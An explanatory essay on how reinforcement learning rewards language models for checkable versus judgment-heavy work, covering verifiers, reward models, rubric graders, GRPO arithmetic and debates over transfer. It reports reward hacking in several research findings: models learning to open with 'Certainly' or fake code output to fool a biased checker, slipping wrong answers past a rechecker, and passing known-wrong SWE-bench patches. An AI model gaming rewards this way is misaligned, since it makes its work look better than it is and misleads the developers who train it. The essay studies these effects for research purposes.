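# Whether AI capability gains will concentrate in easily verified domains

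## How models are trained on checked and on judged work

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. During post-training, developers adjust it to do useful work, and they now do much of this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can do the scoring in milliseconds when the task is a sum, but nobody has a program that can grade strategic advice.

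That difference underlies a disagreement about where AI will improve. *Checkable work* means tasks whose results can be marked right or wrong quickly and cheaply, by a program or against a reference answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. *Judgment-heavy work* means tasks with no quick, agreed test of success, such as choosing a research direction or advising a client. Some researchers expect models to become very strong at checkable work and stay uneven at judgment-heavy work. Others expect the gains to spread to judgment-heavy work, or think that something other than checkability determines where models improve.

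Two tasks will serve as running examples. The first is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. This contest problem appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of training a reasoning model. The second task is to write a two-page memo recommending one of three directions to a research director who can fund one project next year.

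### The training loop

For the contest problem, the model writes several attempts, choosing words with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The scorer gives each attempt a number, the *reward*. The training procedure compares the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the text of the better attempts a little more probable and the text of the worse ones a little less. Then it moves on to the next problem. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or more than five million attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

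DeepSeek supplied only rewards during this stage, with no worked solutions. Doing without solutions makes the method attractive but also limits it, because this training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces occasionally.

### Four ways to score an attempt

A *verifier* is a program or procedure that marks an answer right or wrong. For the contest problem, the model must put its final answer in a marked box, and the verifier compares it with an answer key. For a programming problem, the verifier runs the code against a set of tests. Training that takes its reward from a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An answer-key verifier doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess after bad algebra gets the same reward as a correct derivation.

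The memo has no answer key. The director could fund all three directions and compare the results in two years, but training needs thousands of scores. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans, a task similar to writing the memo, and ruled out running the proposed experiments as too slow and expensive. A program could check that the memo fills two pages and names one of the three directions, but training on that check would reward any memo that did both, even if its advice was bad.

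A *reward model* is a neural network trained on human preferences to score answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is easier than writing an ideal answer, and the network learns scores that predict their picks. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual formula, where r is the score:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

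If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should pick A about 73% of the time. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A reward model can score both the memo and the contest solution, but in each case it estimates how much people would like the answer, without checking it against an answer key.

An *AI judge* is a language model asked to grade another model's answer. A *rubric grader* is an AI judge that marks the answer against a written list of criteria and adds up the marks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes the reward as the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Suppose the memo's rubric has two essential criteria (it compares all three directions, and it says what early result should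 stop the project), one important criterion (it estimates the cost) and one optional criterion (it names the staff needed). A memo that meets every criterion except the stopping rule scores 2.0 out of 3.0, or 0.67. The paper notes that RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, which for the contest problem is "the answer matches the key".

Goel and colleagues used a language model to extract ten grading criteria per task from published papers. For a project on improving software documentation, one criterion required the method to run without manual work and another required a rule for when to stop revising. The grader, a frozen copy of the model from before training, had access to the rubric, but the model writing the plan did not. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed in *PaperGym* that even hidden criteria can leak when developers draw the question and the criteria from the same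 text, because a model can then earn the reward by paraphrasing the question. They put this leakage at 11.9% to 34.1% in existing data sets and cut it to 3.7% by taking the question from a paper's goals and the criteria from its methods and experiments.

A *holistic* AI judge is told to read the whole answer and rate it, say from 1 to 10, without a checklist. It needs no special preparation to grade the memo, the contest solution or an apology letter. It has to follow the algebra in the contest solution itself unless someone gives it the answer key. For the memo, it relies on whatever standard of quality it absorbed in its own training.

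### What the training maximises

Write x for a task, y for an attempt, π for the model (as a set of probabilities over possible attempts) and E for the average over tasks and attempts. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, set the two standard objectives side by side. RLVR looks for the π that maximises

E( v(x, y) ), where v(x, y) = 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

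This is simply the model's pass rate. Training against a reward model maximises

E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is needed because r is an estimate based on people's comparisons of a limited set of answers. The further the model drifts from answers like those, the less evidence supports r's scores. Without a penalty, training can push the model towards answers that r overrates.

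Practice does not always match the formulas. DeepSeek kept a small penalty when training R1-Zero, even though a verifier supplied the reward. Goel and colleagues removed the penalty even though their reward came from an AI judge. In their tests on a smaller model, removing it raised the share of rubric items satisfied from 23.3% to 29.7%, as graded by a stronger judge not used in training.

### Eight attempts, worked through

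Neither objective specifies how to update the model from a batch of rewards. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), computes an *advantage* for each attempt by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

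Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the contest problem and two reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation also sets the strength of the update. The standard deviation peaks at 0.5, when four attempts pass and four fail, and is zero when all eight have the same result. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about two times in three and learn nothing from them. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups that produce no update at 44%.

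If an AI judge that makes occasional random mistakes replaces the program and passes one of the six wrong attempts, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. The three attempts that passed each get +1.29 and the other five each get −0.77, so training strengthens the wrong solution as much as each of the two right ones.

Grading mistakes without a pattern mostly cancel out, because they fall in different places from one problem to the next. If the judge accepts a share f of bad answers and rejects a share m of good ones, the average difference in reward between good and bad answers shrinks from 1 to J = 1 − f − m. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), noise mainly changes how long training takes, as long as J stays above zero. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) largely agree, but add that random errors also lower the final accuracy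 when the training budget is fixed. Judges' grades can be very noisy. When Goel and colleagues had three leading models vote on research plans, the majority vote matched the consensus of human experts only modestly, scoring 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A consistent bias does not average out. Suppose a holistic judge scores eight memos from 0 to 1 and correctly gives two of them 0.7 and six 0.5. The advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, as before, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Now suppose the judge adds 0.1 for confident wording. The two good memos hedge, which is reasonable on an uncertain question, while three of the weak ones are worded confidently.

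| Memos | Deserved score | Advantage, fair judge | Score with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 good, hedged | 0.7 | +1.73 | 0.7 | +1.44 |
| 3 weak, confident | 0.5 | −0.58 | 0.6 | +0.16 |
| 3 weak, hedged | 0.5 | −0.58 | 0.5 | −1.12 |

A bonus worth half the gap in quality is enough to make training encourage three weak memos. The effect is starker when the memos are equally good. If all eight deserve a score of 0.5 and two receive a bonus of 0.01, those two get +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same values as right and wrong answers to the contest problem. Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which would keep these values tiny.

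Real scorers have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on a standard ranking, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. All five scored blunt wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer was hedged. AI judges also favour assertive phrasing, though *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that the effect ranged from slight to very strong depending on how the researchers prompted the judge. Length can also raise scores. In early runs by Goel and colleagues, the plans grew much longer because longer plans touch more rubric items and AI judges tend to favour length anyway. The team therefore penalised any plan over 750 words.

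Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors in a checker (noise) with systematic ones (bias). They trained two small models on chains of decimal sums, using a perfect checker to which they deliberately added errors. With the checker intact, success rose from roughly 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors delayed the rise without much changing where it ended. When the checker also passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it. Success then stalled at a middling level, because almost every attempt earned full reward and comparing attempts within a group gave almost no training signal. When the rewarded word was "python", success dropped to near zero because the models wrote pretend code with invented output instead of doing the arithmetic. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict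 which of these would happen. The outcome depended on how often the models already used the rewarded pattern, and whether it accompanied correct work or replaced it.

### Coverage against gameability

*Coverage* is the share of the tasks people care about that a given kind of reward can score. A reward is *gameable* if a model can raise it without doing the task better, and doing so is called *reward hacking*. Verifiers are harder to game than holistic judges, but they cover few tasks, while holistic judges cover nearly all of them. Rubric graders fall somewhere in between, depending on how specific their criteria are.

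DeepSeek's choices follow this trade-off. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using fixed rules wherever possible, because they resist manipulation, and a learned reward model for free-form answers and creative writing. For R1, the company did not use neural reward models on reasoning tasks, because it had seen models hack them in large training runs. It used them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining verifiers on closed problems with rubrics on open ones worked better than using either alone.

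The same trade-off appears even in mathematics, the most checkable subject. A model might answer the contest problem with √(a − 3/4) − 1/2, which equals the answer in the key but is written differently. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) that rule-based verifiers are right more than 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but reject about 14% of correct answers, and more as the models being graded get stronger. Having a small language model recheck the rejected answers raised the trained model's average score from 55.0 to 57.3. When the team fine-tuned a rechecking model to grade more accurately, the model in training learned to get wrong answers past it, and the best score fell to 55.6.

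So checkability is a matter of degree, even before one considers that tasks also differ in how fast and how cheaply anyone can check them. Gupta and Joshi collected error rates that show the spread:

| Scorer | Material | Good work rejected | Bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | Competition mathematics | 10.4% | 0% |
| AI judge as verifier | Competition mathematics | 16.2% | 33.6% |
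| Weak rubric grader | Medical criteria | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak rubric grader | Science criteria | 4.4% | 19.8% |

The rubric rows somewhat overstate the graders' accuracy, because the graders were compared with a panel of stronger AI models, which can make the same mistakes. Programs are also sometimes too lenient rather than too strict. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Even Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, which may not capture the intended problem.

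Some parts of judgment-heavy work can be checked. A program can confirm that the memo's budget adds up and that the papers it cites exist, but it cannot determine whether the recommended direction is right.

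## The case that gains will concentrate in checkable work

The case for concentration rests on how much more a model can practise when checking is cheap.

### Verifier's law

The best-known version of this argument is AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), which starts from the fact that doing a task and checking it can take very different amounts of effort. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team may spend years writing the code behind a site like Instagram, yet anyone can quickly see whether the site works. For other tasks, the effort is similar. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in five seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

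Wei then states the law. The ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. "Proportional" is loose, because verifiability has no unit, but the essay breaks it down into five properties. The contest problem has most of them, and the memo has few:

| Property | Meaning | Contest problem | Memo |
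|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which answers are good | Yes | No, experts disagree |
| Fast to verify | Checking takes seconds | Yes | No, results take two years |
| Scalable to verify | Many answers can go through at once | Yes | Only with AI judges |
| Low noise | The score tracks quality closely | Mostly | No, good projects can fail through bad luck |
| Continuous reward | The score ranks answers from worse to better | No, only right or wrong | Yes, in principle |

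The contest problem lacks the last property, and so do most AI benchmarks. Wei doesn't consider this a serious obstacle, because averaging right-or-wrong results over many examples gives a graded measure.

The five properties matter because they let a model learn more in a given time. When they hold, developers can update the model many times, and each update carries a lot of information. Wei gives the same explanation for why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

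One of the essay's examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one, a task with all five properties. Researchers normally worry that a model will do well only on the problems it trained on, but that doesn't matter here because the goal is to solve that one problem. Wei predicted that AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. The result would be a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

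The law alone doesn't imply a jagged edge, because it only concerns training on a task directly, and a model might get better at writing memos by learning from other tasks. The essay doesn't discuss that possibility.

### What a model can practise

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reaches a similar view in *Verifiability* (2025) by comparing AI with earlier computing. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify its steps, as in typing or bookkeeping. Now, he says, the best predictor is whether a program can score the result, because training can then find a solution that nobody could have written by hand. The AI must be able to practise the task, so the task must be *resettable* (the model can start again), *efficient* (it can make many attempts) and *rewardable* (an automated process scores each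 attempt).

These conditions overlap with Wei's, but Karpathy also requires that a task can be reset, which rules out much work that has lasting effects. A model can retry a coding task from the same files, but the research director can't get this year's budget back. Unlike Wei, Karpathy doesn't require an objective truth. The essay's examples of fast-moving areas include the amount of time people spend watching videos, which a program can measure although no video is "correct". A task can therefore meet all three conditions and still train a model towards a poor goal.

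Karpathy sees two ways AI could improve at tasks that fail the conditions: other training might generalise to them, or models could imitate human examples, which is weaker. These tasks include creative and strategic work, and work that mixes real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

In spring 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, asked in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* where else developers could grade answers automatically, and how far gains in those areas would spill over into others. Progress will be rapid in all domains only if automatic grading extends to many more areas or the gains spill over widely.

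Toner also pointed out that this kind of training works when answers are easy to check, not, as is often said, when questions have a definite answer. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to learn it. A poem written to fit a set of constraints has no single right answer, yet checking the constraints is easy. Toner was more hopeful than Wei, and guessed that automatic grading would reach only a small proportion of useful tasks but that the spillover would be large enough for small, hand-made data sets to cover many of the others. In a talk that October, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner listed difficulty of verification first among the reasons AI might stay uneven, with business strategy, event planning and arranging children's summer camps as examples.

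By 2026 companies were presenting the contrast as an established fact. The abstract of Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in research planning and strategy. Scale sells evaluation and training data, and the abstract promotes its rubric method and training environments, so the company profits if customers accept this diagnosis. The evidence in the abstract is also weaker than the claim. One result is that AI agents could complete only about 2.5% of a set of paid freelance projects, but this doesn't show that they failed because the work was hard to check. Another is that 70–80% of failures on a set of visual tasks came from misperceived images, which is a different problem from difficulty of checking.

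### Checking while working

Checks are also useful after training. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a verifier can identify the attempt that worked. Without a verifier, as when the task is to write a memo, there is no sure way to choose among the 100 attempts.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives ease of verification as the main reason current models' abilities are uneven. On a large programming project, a model can write a test suite, run its code against the tests, fix what fails and repeat as long as the budget lasts. It makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them before they do lasting damage.

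The post measures the effect in *time horizons*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research put the 50% time horizon in March 2026 at between a month and several years. That was roughly 20 times the time horizon on the task suite of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The author had expected a ratio of about four.

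The author also tried an automated set-up on several large tasks. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, it produced what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work. On a hard but checkable AI research task, it made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. The models working on that task were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, so easy checking was not enough when progress depended on having the right idea. These are one researcher's estimates, on tasks the post doesn't identify.

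Redwood Research then ranks tasks by who can check them, from easiest to hardest. The first group is tasks the AI can check as it works. The second is tasks that developers can score in training but the AI can't readily check for itself, and the third is tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Redwood estimates that performance drops much more between the first and second groups than between the second and third. If so, much of the gap comes from whether the AI can check its work as it goes, and a better training reward for memos would close less of it than verifier's law suggests.

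*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* statistically tested several explanations for the spike, using records of AI agents doing METR's tasks, and found little or no support for any of them. Its author thought this was mostly because of limits in the method and data, so the result is inconclusive.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the case for concentration is:

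1. Reinforcement learning has driven most of the recent gains.
2. Reinforcement learning on a large scale needs a cheap and reliable reward.
3. Only some domains supply one.
4. What models learn in those domains transfers only partly to others.
5. So the gap between checkable and judgment-heavy work will persist or widen.

There is fair evidence that reinforcement learning drove the gains. Karpathy, in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, credits most of that year's progress to longer runs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that three of four capability measures began rising two to three times as fast when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Since then, Epoch AI's overall index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training.

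But developers changed several things within the same few months. They used more reinforcement learning, let models write out long chains of reasoning and used more computing power on each question, and the trend lines don't show how much each change contributed. WeirdML, the measure that did not speed up, also fits poorly with a simple version of the view, because its tasks are checkable. Models get five tries to submit working code, without tools, and a program scores the result. Epoch AI suggests that labs had not aimed their training at such restricted conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Karpathy has since named a second factor besides verifiability, which is how much attention labs give a task in training, according to a summary of a 2026 talk reposted on MarketNews.

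A cheap reward lets the model make more training attempts. Toner points out that if people grade every attempt, the model gets only as many as the developer can pay graders for, and harder tasks need scarcer graders. With automatic grading, the main limit is computing power. The reward must also be reliable. Random grading errors mainly slow training down, as the decimal-sum experiments showed, but a consistent bias can ruin it. Karpathy says labs can train on verifiable rewards for so long because they are "non-gameable". That is too strong, since known-wrong patches could often pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The argument requires only that verifiers be harder to game than the alternatives.

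The premise about transfer carries the most weight. Suppose all work improves by g points a year from sources such as better pre-training, and reinforcement learning adds r points to checkable work. If a share t of that extra gain transfers, then each year

- checkable work improves by g + r,
- judgment-heavy work improves by g + t·r,
- the gap grows by (1 − t)·r.

The values g = 6 and r = 8, taken from Epoch's index, can illustrate the model, although the index doesn't measure the two kinds of work separately. With no transfer, judgment-heavy work improves by 6 points a year and the gap grows by 8. With three-quarters transfer (t = 0.75), judgment-heavy work improves by 12 points a year and the gap still grows by 2. The gap can therefore widen even while judgment improves very fast. In this model the gap grows whenever t is below 1, so the important dispute is about how large t is. The model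 leaves out any gains from training directly on judgment-heavy work, for instance with AI judges.

Those who expect concentration think t is small. One Redwood Research author finds that models have poor "taste" and "judgment" in many domains, and that both are improving substantially more slowly than general ability to carry out tasks. The author suggests that taste comes mainly from pre-training or from reinforcement learning in the same domain, that it doesn't currently carry over well between domains, and that pre-training is progressing at perhaps a half to a third of the overall pace. These are impressions formed while supervising AI research projects, and the author allows that unusually fast pre-training progress in 2026 might remove the weakness. Experiments that train a model on one kind of task and test it on another give more direct evidence on t.

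### Benchmarks favour checkable work

Wei supports verifier's law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far. Wei also notes that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has the first four properties, and that one without them would struggle to become popular. That weakens the benchmark record as evidence, because if researchers rarely build benchmarks from hard-to-check tasks, there is little to compare the easy-to-check ones against. Most solved benchmarks will then be easy to check whether or not checkability makes tasks easier to learn.

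The same selection affects forecasts. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that long software projects contain many "fuzzy" tasks, where the goal is unclear or success is hard to confirm, and that benchmark builders leave these out because they are hard to grade. Scores on long benchmark tasks may therefore overstate what models can do on long real ones. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* compares this to searching under a streetlight. Labs add to the distortion by targeting the benchmarks. Karpathy describes teams building training environments similar to the benchmark tasks, which raises scores there without necessarily raising ability elsewhere.

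Selection could also hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* raises the possibility that ability at hard-to-check work builds up unnoticed and then appears suddenly. Suppose a useful memo needs ten sound judgments in a row. If a model gets each one right 80% of the time, 11% of its memos will be entirely sound. At 95%, 60% will be. Someone who only checked whether the memos were usable would see little improvement for years, then a jump.

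Defenders of the concentration view have two replies. One is that their argument rests on how training works, so it doesn't depend on benchmarks. That is true of the premises about reward, but the size of the transfer has to be measured. The better reply is to have people score the work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this for 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. The choice of tasks can't explain this difference, because both standards applied to the same code. The result shows that automatic scores overstated how useful the work was, but not which kind of ability was improving faster. METR's November 2026 evaluation included more open-ended tasks and still found models weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *Media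 Monitor* (2026).

### Checking can be as hard as doing

Some people are optimistic about AI progress in judgment-heavy work because they think recognising good work is easier than producing it. Toner gives the example of a person who can't design a logo but can tell a professional one from an amateur one. If this holds widely, an AI judge could train a model to do work that the judge couldn't do itself.

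*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, another LessWrong post, disputes the idea that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. People often take this idea from computer science, where most experts believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check. But NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this belief doesn't show that checking is easier for other problems. The post's counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial, since a single line that prints a word will do, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

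A commenter replied that in practice nobody has to judge every possible program. A manager who receives one that might run forever can send it back and ask for a version that obviously stops. The commenter added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that catching a reasonable share of fraud takes far less effort than committing it. The post's author answered that this fails against an adversary who looks for whatever will fool the checker. The commenter countered that a second AI could point out the flaw, and that a reported security hole is easy to confirm by demonstrating the attack. Another participant objected that confirming reported holes never proves that none remain.

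Reinforcement learning puts a checker under this kind of adversarial pressure without anyone intending it, because it strengthens whatever the checker accepts. Rewarding only easily confirmed answers works well for proofs, but for the memo it would favour the project that is easiest to defend on paper over the one most likely to succeed. Some judgments can't be confirmed even with a proof. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of an AI that offers a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for its buyer's long-term values. The buyer can't check the proof, because nobody knows their own values well enough to tell whether its assumptions are right.

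Experiments give the idea some support in checkable domains. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models checked answers better, relative to how well they solved the problems, on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school and contest mathematics than on tasks such as multiplying matrices. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models graded the steps of their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, and each graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is an easy standard to meet, because a model that marked every step "correct" would already make the two shares equal.

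The objection gives reason to doubt that AI judges will extend gains to tasks that are hard to verify, so it mostly supports the case for concentration. It doesn't refute verifier's law, which concerns tasks that are easy to verify, and Wei himself gives examples of tasks that are not.

### Making a task checkable

More tasks can become checkable, though. Wei points out that effort spent in advance can make a task easier to verify, as answer keys do for contest problems and test suites do for code. If an engineer needs eight hours to write tests for a task and 20 minutes to judge each attempt by reading it, the tests save time after 24 attempts. Training can reach that number quickly, since R1-Zero made 16 attempts at a question in a single step.

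One program can check answers to a whole family of problems. *RLVE* (2025) pairs a program that generates problems at adjustable difficulty with one that checks the answers. For Sudoku, the checker tests whether the grid obeys the rules, so it needs no stored solution and accepts any valid one. Writing the checker sometimes requires finding a shortcut. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. A program can check a proposed product with about three million, by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of 1,000 numbers and comparing the results. This almost always exposes a mistake.

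AI can now do part of this preparation. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes verifiers for tasks that lack them. On four benchmarks, its verdicts agreed with the official ones more closely than those of seven general-purpose set-ups running the same model. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the generated verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official verifiers more often accepted wrong ones. For training, a verifier that is too strict is usually safer than one that is too lenient, because it slows learning but gives the model less to exploit. In all four benchmarks, a program can check whether a task succeeded by running something, so the results provide little evidence about work like the memo.

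*9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* argues that tasks are also hard to check for different reasons, and compares the usual two-way split to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter there expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the others. Money can buy an answer key for a chemistry question, since a laboratory can run the reaction. Money helps less with the memo, because a lab could collect old funding decisions and look up how the chosen projects turned out, but nobody knows what the rejected ones would have achieved.

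## The case that gains will spread to judgment-heavy work

Labs train the same model to solve algebra contest problems and to write memos. Every training step adjusts the same parameters, so practice on the problems also changes how the model writes memos, for better or worse. People who expect gains to spread think it mostly improves the memos. They also expect gains from advances in pre-training and algorithms, which don't depend on a verifier, and from better AI judges, which would let developers train directly on work that no program can score.

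### Habits that carry over

Training on algebra problems can strengthen habits that aren't specific to algebra. Squaring both sides of the contest equation twice leaves four candidate solutions, but only one satisfies the original equation. A model that adds up all four gets 0, which is wrong, and earns no reward. A model that substitutes each candidate into the original equation rules out three and gets the right answer, so training strengthens the habit of checking. Planning before starting and abandoning an approach that isn't working can also earn rewards. A model that rereads its memo might notice that the project it recommends costs more than the director can spend.

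In a February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported already seeing "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". Amodei compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pre-training. GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, was trained mostly on fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as labs expand it from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. If he is right, the share t of the gain that transfers rises as training broadens, and early experiments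 with narrow training will underestimate it.

The comparison is weakened by the breadth of GPT-2's training data. The web contains plenty of advice, criticism and strategy, so GPT-2 had seen examples of nearly everything. Adding spreadsheets and web browsing to mathematics and code makes reinforcement learning more varied, but all of these tasks may still be checkable. Amodei also has some doubt, and names planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR and writing a novel as tasks where models might fall short. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary on LessWrong, mostly agrees with Amodei but expects models to do less well outside the tasks they trained on. It adds that more work is verifiable than people think, because many large tasks have verifiable parts.

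Other evidence for transfer mostly comes from checkable tasks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game Epoch keeps secret, and that they write large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Labs probably hadn't trained on the game, so this is real generalisation, but Epoch considers it unclear how far it extends to harder-to-verify tasks. In a July 2025 thread quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that new general-purpose techniques had made models much better at hard-to-verify tasks. His example was a model that wrote proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof several pages long is harder to grade than a single number, but mathematicians agree on what makes a proof correct, and there is no such agreement for the memo.

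In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked three researchers which technical obstacle would best explain a lack of superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that models might excel at everything people turn into a benchmark or training environment, but never generalise well enough to cope with the real world. Millidge thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces such generalisation in practice.

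John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed that progress could stall in this way. He was concerned that models hold up the work wherever they have worse judgment or can't check themselves well enough, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times as productive. He expects each new model to catch up in some of these areas, but finds it hard to predict how many more rounds that will take.

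Schulman's point about self-checking also implies a limit to how much general habits can help. A model could learn to check everything it writes and still get little from checking a judgment, because rereading a memo can't show whether the project it recommends will succeed.

### Pre-training and algorithms

Pre-training needs no verifier because the next word of the text serves as the answer. The text includes referee reports, business histories and arguments about which projects deserve money, so a model that gets better at predicting it should learn some of the judgment behind it. Amodei says that pre-training continues to produce gains and that progress depends on a few general inputs, chiefly computing power, large and varied data, longer training, and an objective that keeps working at larger scales. More efficient algorithms also help on every kind of task by getting more out of the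 same computing power.

In the simple model from the previous section, these improvements raise g, the yearly gain that all work shares. They can make AI much better at writing memos without narrowing the gap between its memos and its code. The improvement matters more than the gap to someone who writes memos for a living, though the gap matters more for predicting which jobs AI will take over first.

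### Better models as better judges

If stronger models are also better judges, gains could compound. A better judge rewards memos more accurately, and training on those rewards produces a better model, which can serve as the next judge. Small improvements in judging could matter a lot. Suppose a memo earns 1 if the judge passes it and 0 if not. A judge that passes 40% of bad memos and rejects 40% of good ones gives good memos an average reward only 0.2 higher than bad ones. Cutting both error rates to 20% triples that difference to 0.6.

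Some evidence suggests that judging improves with capability. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), a study of AI judges that favour their own answers, found that bigger models were generally more accurate at both answering questions and judging answers. More capable models were also less likely to be swayed by the order of the two answers.

Developers can also get more out of a given judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys ways to do this. In one, a single model alternates between translating text and grading translations. In another, developers train the model together with the system that writes its rubric, so the criteria can change as the work improves. In a third, developers query the judge several times and reward the model only if every verdict is favourable. If a judge passes 30% of bad work and its mistakes are independent,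 requiring three favourable verdicts cuts that to under 3%. But a judge will often repeat the same mistake, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller.

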